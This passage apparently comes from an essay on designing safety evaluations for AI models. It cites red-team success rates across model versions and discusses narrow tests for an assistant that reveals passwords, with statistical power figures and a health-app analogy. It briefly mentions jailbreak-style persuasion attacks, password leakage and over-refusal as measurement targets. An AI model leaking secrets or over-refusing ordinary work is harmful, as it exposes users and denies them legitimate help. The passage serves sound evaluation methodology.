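The rule should also set an expiry for the claim that the intervention works. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that matched attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on a later point release. The success rate of one low-effort kind of persuasion rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on that release. Results improved for some categories of harm and worsened for others, so a company can't assume that the previous version's results still hold, even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

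### When a narrow test is the better choice

A narrow test is appropriate when the claim is equally narrow. If a company finds that its assistant reveals passwords in one type of conversation, and wants to claim only that it has reduced that failure, it can use all its test prompts on varied examples of it. With 1,080 prompts in one stratum, it could reliably detect a reduction of about 4.6 points, compared with 11 points in each stratum if it divided the prompts among six. It should still run a small check for over-refusal and new failures elsewhere, because a fix can do harm outside its target.

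Narrow test sets also suit early research. A researcher who wants to know whether an idea works at all should keep most features of the test items the same, so that a change in the result has few possible explanations. Simonsohn argues that five to ten well-chosen items can be enough for this. However, a narrow test may lead researchers to discard a good idea, as a test on short prompts could have done with the better Gemini probe. They can reduce this risk by choosing inputs where they expect the intervention to help and where the existing system fails often enough for an improvement to show.

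Success in a narrow test can then justify a broader one. *Adaptive Designs in Fast-Track Registration Processes for Digital Health Applications* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for health apps, based on German guidance. An app can receive temporary registration if a pilot study finds at least the minimum worthwhile effect and there is a credible plan for a second study. The paper proposes giving the second study at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect seen in the pilot, or a smaller one. Planning for a smaller effect is wise when researchers have tried many interventions and kept the best, because its measured benefit is probably partly luck.
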